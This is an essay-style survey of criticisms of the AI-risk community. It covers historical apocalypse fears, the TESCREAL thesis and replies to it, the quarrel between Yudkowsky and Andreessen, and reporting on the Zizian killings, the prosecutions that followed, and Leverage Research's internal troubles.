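Earlier fears about technology make a fairer comparison, and Landau-Taylor traces their history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He doesn't think the older Christian movements are a close match, since they expected Christ to transform the world and not technology to destroy it, although he sees a similar psychological effect on believers. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out, but the public took little notice. He dates the first popular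 fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. By 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin was telling Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. The Second World War killed roughly 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

Later fears included radioactive fallout from "cobalt bombs", mass starvation from overpopulation, exhausted mines, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, based on weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these descriptions without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest,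 though nobody has refuted the original argument.

He thinks AI doomers are now making the same leap from "possible" to "soon". One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. When critics took its title as a prediction, its authors added a note at the top saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. This is a good reason to be careful with dates, but Landau-Taylor again doesn't claim the pattern refutes the warning, and he grants that technology's power to destroy keeps growing.

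Some of his failed apocalypses were also averted because people listened to the warnings. Governments made industry clean up its smoke and waste, and replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also dismisses nuclear war too quickly. Climate scientists still publish models in which a large nuclear war causes worldwide famine, and eighty years without one don't show that it would be survivable. Nuclear weapons exist and the planet is warming, even though warnings about both feature prophets, a sinful humanity and a coming tribulation.

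The failure of every past prediction of extinction is also much weaker evidence against a new one than it looks. Whether nine in ten civilisations like ours survive their first dangerous century or only one in ten does, everyone alive to look back will find that every such prediction has failed. Philosophers disagree about whether our survival should still count for something. This argument covers only extinction, however. Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. That failure does count as evidence, because there would have been survivors to see the prediction come true. The argument removes a bad reason for dismissing a warning of extinction, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the warning.

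Doomers also point out that they name a mechanism. The Panacea Society relied on a sealed box of prophecies, while the four-step argument makes testable claims about how companies train machines and what those machines will tend to do. This is a real difference, because a mechanism lets people check a prediction before its date arrives. But Ehrlich named a mechanism too, and having one doesn't make a prediction correct.

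A field's past forecasts are a better guide to its reliability than its resemblance to a religion. Climate scientists compared 17 old projections of global warming with what happened, and found that all 17 correctly predicted warming and 10 were about right on how fast. AI's record is worse. A 1973 report for the British government found that most researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended in 1992 having achieved little. But in the 2020s, AI systems have often improved faster than forecasters expected. None of this tests the claim that a superintelligence would kill us, since nobody has built one.

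### How often sceptics make the argument

The comparison with religion is common in essays and newspapers, but it may be rare among people who argue about AI at length. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, from 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk, it found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Only one speaker reached an optimistic conclusion by comparing the fear of AI to a religion, and did so only once. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and eight argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI.

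Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they disagreed. About two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what or what will happen, and only about 11% concerned values. The sample is obviously biased, because the podcast mostly invites people who want to talk about science and technology. A sample of journalists and scholars of religion, who make the comparison more often, would have produced a different count.

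The one speaker who compared doom to religion said that when you ask doomers how AI would kill everyone, they make up a mechanism without evidence, and that religious belief works the same way. The complaint is just as strong without the comparison to religion. Doomers usually reply that you can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat you. That is true, but it answers the complaint only if you already accept that AI will be as far above us as a grandmaster is above a beginner, which many of the podcast's optimists don't.

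## The TESCREAL thesis: are seven movements one ideology rooted in eugenics?

Torres's claim that the movement is a secular religion is part of a larger argument that Torres and Timnit Gebru make in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which they drafted in 2023 and published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres coined the acronym, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman AI will soon transform the world), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle that descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

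In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town*, a conversation with Sirius, Torres recalls first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacking it in their second published paper. They then changed their mind and spent about ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before turning against it. Torres therefore knows the texts better than most critics, but also has a personal quarrel with some of the people who wrote them.

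### The argument

Gebru and Torres wanted to know which beliefs drive companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They read what leading figures had written, journalists' reports about money, and histories of eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanism grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, above all through Julian Huxley, and the other movements grew out of transhumanism.
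2. The same people lead, fund and join several of the seven.
3. The seven share a picture of the future, in which posthumans live indefinitely and spread through space unless a catastrophe stops them. They also share the eugenicists' prejudices, especially the habit of ranking people by intelligence.
4. People from these movements founded and funded the leading AI companies.
5. The race to build AGI therefore continues the eugenicists' attempt to create a superior being, and it harms the groups that eugenicists harmed.

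Gebru and Torres attribute these beliefs to the people who set the goals of AGI research and fund it, not to everyone who works on it. Many researchers have never heard of these ideologies, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of the paper, points out. Torres is less careful as a journalist, and wrote in Truthdig that little of what is happening in AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework.

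### What the transhumanists inherited from Huxley

Francis Galton, a scientist and cousin of Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Globaia notes that Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when biotechnology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation instead of by breeding them over many.

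Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1930s he had suggested that long unemployment might be a ground for sterilisation, although he also co-wrote a book attacking Nazi ideas about race.

It is harder to show that later transhumanists took anything from him besides the word. Max More's Extropians distrusted the state, and a programme like California's needed state power. Transhumanism also had other ancestors. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who both became Communists, imagined artificial wombs and colonies in space. A history that began with them could present transhumanism as a branch of Marxism.

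Still, many transhumanists want to improve heredity. Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by up to about 11 points. Philosophers call this "liberal eugenics" because parents, not the state, make the choice. Its defenders say California's programme was an atrocity because officials forced surgery on people, whereas a couple at a fertility clinic forces nothing on anyone.

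Gebru and Torres doubt that the two waves are so clearly separate, and they have a point. Parents who fear that their child will fall behind other children are not choosing very freely, and disabled people can reasonably object to a market that treats lives like theirs as mistakes to avoid. Some transhumanists have also been willing to do without consent. Truthdig mentions a proposal to put "morality-boosting" chemicals in the public water supply. The appeal to free choice is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but it doesn't address the charge of ranking people by their supposed quality.

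None of this shows that building AI is eugenic, because building a machine doesn't change who has children or which children they have. AGI would count as eugenic only if the word covered any attempt to make something smarter than humans, and even that definition wouldn't cover Yudkowsky's demand that nobody make it.

### Race and IQ

The evidence of prejudice in these movements is stronger, and more embarrassing, than the evidence that they descend from eugenics. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, sent the Extropians' mailing list an email about the merits of offensive bluntness. His example was a sentence calling Black people more stupid than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear it.

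Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, describes coming across the email in 2022. Bostrom heard that someone was going through the archive, and in January 2023 he published the email himself with an apology. He said that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it, that it did not represent his views then or now, and that the slur was repulsive. He also said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability wasn't his field, and that he would leave the question to others. Torres says that Bostrom apologised for the slur but never withdrew the claim about intelligence. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom rejected the whole email, but he did leave the question about genes open when he could have closed it. He also complained on his website of a swarm of "bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what mattered. Torres takes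 this as a sign that people who believe they are saving the world find racism trivial.

The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words within days. Oxford investigated and, according to his website, told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

Another case is a private email that Scott Alexander wrote in 2014 and its recipient published in 2021. Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity", a name for the belief in inherited differences between races, was probably partly correct or at least hard to disprove. Wikipedia's article *TESCREAL* summarises a 2024 Guardian report on a conference whose guests included a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist connections. The same circles also give a lot of attention to IQ in general. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist whom Globaia quotes, described an internal scoring system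 that subtracted points for an average IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120.

At least one piece of Torres's evidence is weaker than it looks. Torres quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks as proof of a eugenic fear. The passage raises the possibility that clever people will have too few children, so that humanity evolves into a "less brainy but more fertile species". But the quotation ends just before Bostrom dismisses the danger, pointing out that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that evolution is in any case too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

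Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Quotations from prominent men can't establish how widespread an attitude is, and the condemnations suggest that plenty of members find these opinions disgusting. But prominent men matter more than ordinary members in a movement that offers advice on humanity's future. Anyone deciding whom to trust with that future has good reason to care what Bostrom thinks about race, though his views on race aren't evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

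### One community or several?

Truthdig defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. They are all influential, and the overlap among them is real. But the definition selects people for that overlap, so these examples don't show how common it is within each movement, such as what share of effective altruists are transhumanists. Even in LessWrong's 2024 survey, more readers said they were not effective altruists than said they were.

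Of the seven movements, cosmism fits the thesis worst. Ben Goertzel set out the modern version in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which looked forward to uploaded minds, life among the stars and a "future magic" that could re-engineer space and time. Torres's *TESCREAL*, an entry in an Oxford University Press reference work, traces the movement to the Russian Cosmists of the 19th century, whose founder, Nikolai Fedorov, thought humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Few people seem to hold these ambitions under the name of cosmism. Goertzel is the only person Globaia lists under it, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist and was surprised to learn he was in league with them. Goertzel is probably included because of his part in the history of AGI, but he is a critic of the doomers' "scary idea", so his inclusion is poor evidence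 that the seven movements are united.

The fullest case against treating the seven movements as one creed is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want voters to choose their leaders and the same laws to apply to everyone. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the parties share, but it would be absurd to conclude that they have the same programme. Similarly, Brennan thinks TESCREAL can help an outsider follow arguments in Silicon Valley, whose participants often don't notice how odd their assumptions are. But in Brennan's view, Torres wrongly assumes that a person who accepts one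 of the ideas accepts the rest. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

Torres is most alarmed by what such people might do for the sake of an enormous future. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital lives. With numbers like that, even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would save more lives, in expectation, than there are people alive today, and Torres asks what would then be off limits. Brennan answers that philosophers treat such sums as a paradox to escape and that hardly anyone acts on them. People who reorganise their lives around AI do so because they expect it within decades, not because they have multiplied a tiny probability by a vast number of lives. Brennan adds that concern for future people would normally make climate change more important. The philosopher Toby Ord puts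 the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, which a longtermist would consider an emergency if there were no greater risks. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is.

I find this convincing about most members but less so about the leaders. Torres concedes that not everyone in the bundle holds its most radical views, but replies that the most influential people often do, and Bankman-Fried showed how much damage one of them can cause. Brennan says that the whole community condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, which is a fair reply about the community's values but doesn't address the harm to his customers. Brennan has no reply on race and eugenics, which give Gebru and Torres's paper its subtitle.

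Brennan also objects to the phrase "secular religion". In Torres's account, 20th-century atheists who missed the comfort of religion invented a heaven they could build themselves, with cryonics as resurrection and AGI as a god, or as a demon if it goes wrong. Brennan replies that atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. The parallel fits only doomers who are transhumanists.

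### The objection from the left

In a 2023 essay, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued that the TESCREAL thesis works like a conspiracy theory because it links scattered universities, charities, companies and billionaires into a single toxic plan. Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Sennesh is a neuroscience researcher. Both share some of Gebru and Torres's dislike of the ideologies, and more of their dislike of the billionaires. But they say that each of the seven ideologies has a progressive wing, which the thesis leaves out, and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about the future just when it needs to.

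"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the TESCREAL thesis, because a conspiracy is secret and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published essays, public mailing lists and investments that companies announced. The complaint that the thesis connects people and organisations too loosely is fairer. For instance, Globaia's digest lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy beside the name of Musk's AI company, xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

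Torres told Hendrix in an interview that left-wing transhumanists exist but have contributed little to the more libertarian strain that influenced the race to build AGI. Torres also granted that they may have a point when they complain that the left lacks an equally compelling vision of the future. The reply is reasonable as history, but it considerably weakens the thesis. Hughes's transhumanists descend from Julian Huxley as much as Bostrom's do. If they turned out egalitarian, descent from Huxley doesn't explain why the others didn't, and something else must explain the difference, such as libertarian politics or the people they associated with in the 1990s. Hughes and Sennesh were still criticizing the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

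### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

The thesis faces its hardest test in grouping doomers with effective accelerationists, the people who most despise them. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its followers think that the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of intelligence, and that nobody can stop the combined advance of technology and markets or should try to. Its most powerful supporter, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, compares the doomers to an apocalyptic cult. For a while in 2023 he described himself on his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList", though he may have been joking.

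Torres considers e/acc a variant of the bundle. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Brennan, too, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions, listed in the first three rows of this table.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
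| Is the human mind special? | No | No, on Brennan's reading |
| How much will AI change the future? | Enormously, and soon | Enormously, and soon |
| Should our descendants settle other worlds? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an AI have goals of its own? | Yes, and probably not ours | No more than a toaster can |
| What happens if companies build superintelligence soon? | Everyone dies | Cures for disease, faster growth and cleverer people |
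| What should governments do? | Agree to stop it everywhere, and enforce this with air strikes if they must | Leave companies free to build |
| What would a long delay cost? | Time, which is worth paying | Lives, which makes delay "a form of murder" |

The agreement in the top rows is real, but Andreessen's view of AI casts some doubt on its extent. In a 2023 essay he wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Someone who believes this is imagining a much tamer machine than Yudkowsky is, even if both say that AI will change everything.

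Andreessen's remark about murder also shows how easily critics find the bundle wherever they look. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a longtermist obligation. But the deaths he lists come from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. These kill people who are alive now or will be soon, and you can want to prevent such deaths without thinking about the distant future. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" also names "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as enemies, while preventing existential risk is longtermists' main goal.

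Yudkowsky's statements give Torres better evidence. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI projects. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to rebuild, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres takes this as a sign that a utopian vision motivates him, since a person who cared mainly about the living would not talk so calmly about losing most of them. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and did so again when they armed Ukraine. This defends the policy better than it defends the remark about the stars, which does show that Yudkowsky puts great weight on the distant future. But the remark doesn't show that his case for risking war depends on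 that weight. If he is right that AGI would kill everyone, a war with survivors would be the lesser disaster for people alive today as well.

The seven movements do share similar hopes, but the TESCREAL label can't predict anyone's behaviour. Whether a given TESCREAList wants to build AGI as fast as possible or ban it depends on how likely he thinks it is to kill us, which the shared beliefs don't settle. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) similarly concedes that longtermism can support either the pursuit of AGI or criticism of it. Torres's own position is also awkward, because, as Brennan notes, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That puts Torres far closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the question that matters most to both camps.

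Torres might answer that doomers and accelerationists agree on what deserves attention, and that their quarrel draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Gebru and Torres cite workers in Kenya who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. They also describe a small firm translating Ethiopian languages, whose founders lost investors who assumed that the big companies had made it obsolete. This is a good complaint, but it doesn't depend on whether the movements descend from Galton's eugenics.

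### Did these ideas start the race?

Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains nearly everything an oil company does but perhaps less than half of what AI companies do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started out believing that superintelligence would be the turning point of history. The founders' ties to these movements are well documented.

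The philosopher Seth Lazar, who works on the ethics of AI and has no stake in defending the doomers, finds the account polemical and objects that it leaves out other strands of AI's history. The mathematicians, psychologists and engineers who founded the field wanted general machine intelligence more than two decades before anyone founded an Extropian magazine. The researchers who named the field in 1955 hoped for machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking. Ten years later Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

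Gebru and Torres do mention the 1955 proposal. They correctly say that researchers gave up such grand talk after the field's early promises failed, and that Goertzel and Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, revived it in the 2000s. But the ambition the two men revived came from computer science, so the thesis fails as an account of where the idea originated, though it holds up as an account of who brought AGI back into fashion.

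### Systems with a defined purpose

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety tests. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but nobody can do the same for a system that is supposed to do anything. The builders of such systems also disagree about what they are building. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel once wrote of a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model meant to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, but took the public demonstration down after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal's special issue, gave Hendrix the contrasting example of a system that only diagnoses disease,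 which people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling.

The obvious objection is that people already test general-purpose tools, such as computers, separately for each use. A hospital can check how well a general model reads X-rays without knowing how well it writes poems. This works as long as the model does only what the hospital asks, but it works less well for an agent that can choose its own steps. For such agents, Gebru and Torres's worry resembles that of the doomers, who also say that nobody can verify how such a system will behave in situations its makers never tried. Many doomers would gladly endorse the recommendation, because they don't object to narrow systems and building only those would rule out the kind of AI they fear.

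The recommendation doesn't depend on the history either. If general systems can't be tested, that is a reason not to build them, whether the idea came from Galton or Simon.

### The term in recent scholarship

The acronym is now established in academic writing, mostly among critics of the AI companies. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper by AI researchers, cites Gebru and Torres among those who question the motives behind AGI. The science writer Adam Becker, whose book on Silicon Valley's futurists Lawfare reviewed, describes the same scene but calls its ideology "sprawling and ill defined". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces Gebru and Torres's own talk of millenarian delusion to theological disputes of the early 20th century, much as they trace the doomers' ideas to eugenics. Neither origin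 can show that the ideas themselves are wrong.

*Whose Safety* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts nearly all of the thesis. It adds the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that European thought has long passed off one kind of person as humanity in general, and applies this to the "humanity" that AI safety researchers promise to protect. This raises a sharper question than the one about Huxley, because it concerns who gets a say now. But the paper also repeats the claim that fear of an apocalypse has driven members of the bundle to try to build AGI first. That describes Altman and Musk well enough, but not Yudkowsky, who has spent years asking them to stop.

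## The Zizians and other splinter groups: does the community produce cults?

Torres asks what people might do if they believed an enormous future depended on them. Police have linked six deaths since 2022 to a small group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists. Outsiders call its members Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. Former members of other groups in the same circles have described psychological harm, but not violence.

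### From a protest to six deaths

LaSota, a computer engineering graduate from Alaska, moved to the Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety. She attended CFAR's workshops and wrote a blog that attracted a few followers, but fell out with both CFAR and MIRI. In November 2019 she and three others, wearing robes and Guy Fawkes masks, blocked the way into a retreat centre north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding a reunion. They accused the two organisations of covering up sexual misconduct and discriminating against transgender women. Police arrested all four. The authorities allege that LaSota later faked her own death to evade the charges, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

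The first of the six deaths came in November 2022. Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham and Emma Borhanian were living in box trucks on land they rented from Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California. Two days before the sheriff's office was due to evict them, Dao asked Lind for help with a leak, Courthouse News reports. Someone hit him on the head, and he woke with a shattered skull and a samurai sword through his torso. Lind drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham.

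On New Year's Eve 2022 someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their Pennsylvania home. Prosecutors say their daughter Michelle had become estranged from them and involved with the group earlier that year.

In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Days later, US Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed the passenger, Felix Bauckholt. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* reported that Youngblut and Maximilian Snyder, the man accused of killing Lind, had applied for a marriage licence two months earlier.

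Two of the six people who died were members of the group. Lind shot Borhanian while defending himself, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Members may have killed the other four, but news reports often describe all six deaths as killings by the group.

### The state of the prosecutions

In February 2025 a landowner in western Maryland found LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank living in trucks near his home, and police arrested them. A year later seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. Since then prosecutors have brought new charges and one defendant has left jail on bail, but news reports up to November 2026 mention no conviction for any of the killings.

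| Defendant | Accusation | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Dao and Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind and murder of Borhanian, 2022 | Trial repeatedly postponed; Dao's case on hold in February 2026 over competence to stand trial |
| Snyder | Murder of Lind, 2025 | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Zajko | Murder of her parents, 2022; lying to a gun dealer; gun, drug and other charges in Maryland | Murder charges brought in June 2026; she denies killing them |
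| Youngblut | Murder of Maland, 2025 | Pleaded not guilty; faces a possible death sentence; hearing scheduled for 23 November 2026 |
| LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive; gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Representing herself in the federal gun case as of November 2026 |
| Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland | Released on bail in February 2026 |

Prosecutors have charged Dao and Leatham with murder for Borhanian's death, even though Lind fired the shot, because they hold the two responsible for the attack that led to the shooting. The Independent reports that the case has stalled over mental competence, vegan diets and Dao's identity, because Dao once gave the court a different name. Hernandez reports in *Man connected with Bay Area cult-like group Zizians appears in Vallejo court* that prosecutors say Snyder killed Lind to stop him testifying. Courthouse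 News states Snyder's guilt as fact, though no jury has decided it.

The prosecutor in the Zajko case told reporters, "We don't have a smoking gun." According to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, his main evidence is text messages, a recording of someone outside the house saying "Mom", and shell casings from Zajko's backyard in Vermont that match those at the scene. He thinks she had accomplices but doesn't know who they were. Zajko has suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports that the police found no gun in the house, which is hard to reconcile with her suggestion.

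In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyer complained in July 2026 about an 18-month wait for the government's evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent*, 2026). The judge has since begun to supervise the exchange of evidence herself (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026).

As of 2025, prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the killings, according to Courthouse News. The federal case against her concerns several guns, including a .50 calibre rifle (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive*). She has decided to represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). No court has yet considered whether she directed any of the violence.

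### Borrowed ideas and new ones

The group took some of its reasoning about threats from the rationalists' decision theory, particularly the argument for never giving in to blackmail, which also came up in the basilisk debate. LaSota went further and wrote that people should fight back against any coercion, whatever the consequences for themselves, so that nobody thinks it worth trying.

This extension fails in a case like Lind's. The original argument concerns threats made only to get something out of you. A landlord whose tenants have stopped paying rent wants them gone anyway, so refusing to give in doesn't remove his reason for evicting them. Deterrence also works only on someone who can foresee the retaliation, and Lind apparently thought he was just going to look at a leak. But it isn't clear that decision theory had anything to do with the attack, since tenants facing eviction have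 attacked landlords without it.

The group's moral views also drew on effective altruism. Many effective altruists are vegans who think the suffering of farmed animals is among the world's worst problems. People kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, so if an animal's life counts as much as a human's, this is worse than any war in history. Effective altruists who worry about it mostly fund campaigns against cages. LaSota regarded most people as complicit in mass murder, and some of LaSota's followers called themselves "vegan Sith", after the villains of *Star Wars*.

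Fear of an AI catastrophe brought LaSota to California, and she worried that an AI built to serve human values would do nothing for animals. Fear of AI may help to explain why the group's members met, but it doesn't explain whom they are accused of killing. Lind, the Zajkos and Maland had nothing to do with AI, unlike Sam Altman, whose home was attacked in 2026.

LaSota's strangest teachings were her own. She taught that each half of the brain is a separate person with its own gender, that each half is either good or not, and that very few people have two good halves. Followers tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time. Nothing in the Sequences resembles these ideas, although a follower who had learned to distrust common sense may have found them easier to accept.

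### Leverage Research and the accounts of 2021

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to develop a theory of psychology. Its staff tried the theory out on themselves and one another, hoping to become capable enough to fix the world's problems. It also organised some of the first effective altruism conferences. The original organisation broke up in 2019, and Anders kept the name for a much smaller one. Leverage Research had little to do with LaSota, and nobody has accused it of violence.

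In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of her time there. She wrote that the group believed it might be the world's best hope, and that people in it examined the minds of colleagues they also had power over. Near the end, she said, her faction held sessions of two to six hours to identify "demons" that it thought rival factions had planted in its members' heads. She wrote that she had symptoms of trauma long after she left.

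Anders responded with a public letter of sympathy, and Leverage opened an inquiry, which reported in 2022 that most former members considered the experience positive overall and a few considered it very negative. Leverage ran the inquiry itself, so people who distrusted Leverage had little reason to take part. But the two accounts are compatible, because a group can be good for most of its members and still seriously harm a few.

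Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, to publish her own on LessWrong that month. She blamed her 2017 psychotic episode partly on a workplace where people kept research secret even from colleagues, and where many believed that the world might soon end and that a careless disclosure could hasten it. Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the influence of a separate circle around Michael Vassar, who distrusted MIRI and CFAR. Taylor disputed his explanation, and some of her former colleagues remembered MIRI quite differently. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked at CFAR said managers there had practised psychological techniques on their staff, but former CFAR employees denied this.

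Curzi and Taylor signed their names and had little to gain, so their descriptions of what happened to them deserve weight. The cause is harder to establish, because psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, when many people join these organisations, and because Taylor had read Curzi's account when she wrote her own. Anna Salamon, a founder of CFAR, gave the wider criticism some support when she told NBC News in 2025 that in hindsight CFAR had been creating the conditions for a cult.

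### Why such groups form

Ozy Brennan tried to explain the pattern in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", a 2025 essay for Asterisk. Brennan counted about half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and interviewed people who had been in or near them.

According to Brennan, the Sequences attract people by leading them to expect that they can learn to think far better than others and use this skill to save the world. Those who move to Berkeley to learn it find group houses and ordinary jobs instead, and some remain open to anyone who claims to have the real method. Rationalists also take pride in acting on their conclusions. Most people ignore clever arguments for doing something bizarre, even good ones, and this protects them from acting on bad ones.

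Brennan's next factor is high stakes. People who believe their small group may decide whether humanity survives can come to see sleep, friendships and ordinary decency as luxuries. This factor is the most closely tied to the AI warning, but a group can have it without caring about AI. Leverage, for example, hoped to save the world through psychology.

The remaining factors concern how the groups lived. The people Brennan interviewed described spending hours analysing one another's motives. Nothing outside the group could prove such an analysis wrong, whereas a team writing software finds out when the software doesn't run. Members also tended to live, work and socialise with the same people, so leaving meant losing a home, a job and most of their friends at once.

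The explanation is plausible, but Brennan started from groups that had gone wrong. Many Berkeley houses contain young idealists who live together, fear AI and talk about their feelings, and most of these houses don't go wrong in the same way. Without interviews there, it is hard to tell which factors matter.

Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of trouble in 2007, before LessWrong existed. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", he argued that any group with an unusual goal, even a good one, would drift towards treating its members as good and outsiders as bad unless it constantly resisted. He compared such a group to a cool house in summer, which warms up once someone turns off the air conditioning.

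In another post he described how a group can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten members have 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% confidence in a doctrine, an average of 55%. If the three most doubtful members leave, the average among the rest rises to 70%. The group has also lost the people most likely to object to the next strange idea.

Yudkowsky's explanation would apply equally to a political party or a diet, while Brennan's depends on traits that rationalists have more than most people do. They agree that good intentions and knowledge of biases are not enough protection, and LaSota's followers, who had plenty of both, are evidence for that.

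### Is the wider community a high-control group?

"Cult" is partly an insult, so it helps to replace the word with features an outsider can observe. A high-control group isolates its members from other people and sources of information, makes them depend on a leader, and punishes them for disagreeing or leaving. The table compares the Zizians, Leverage in its last years as Curzi described it, and the wider rationalist community on these features.

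| | Zizians | Leverage, on Curzi's account | Wider community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Strong: members lived together in trucks, and some broke with their families | Considerable: work, housing and friends overlapped | Weak for most, but considerable in parts of Berkeley |
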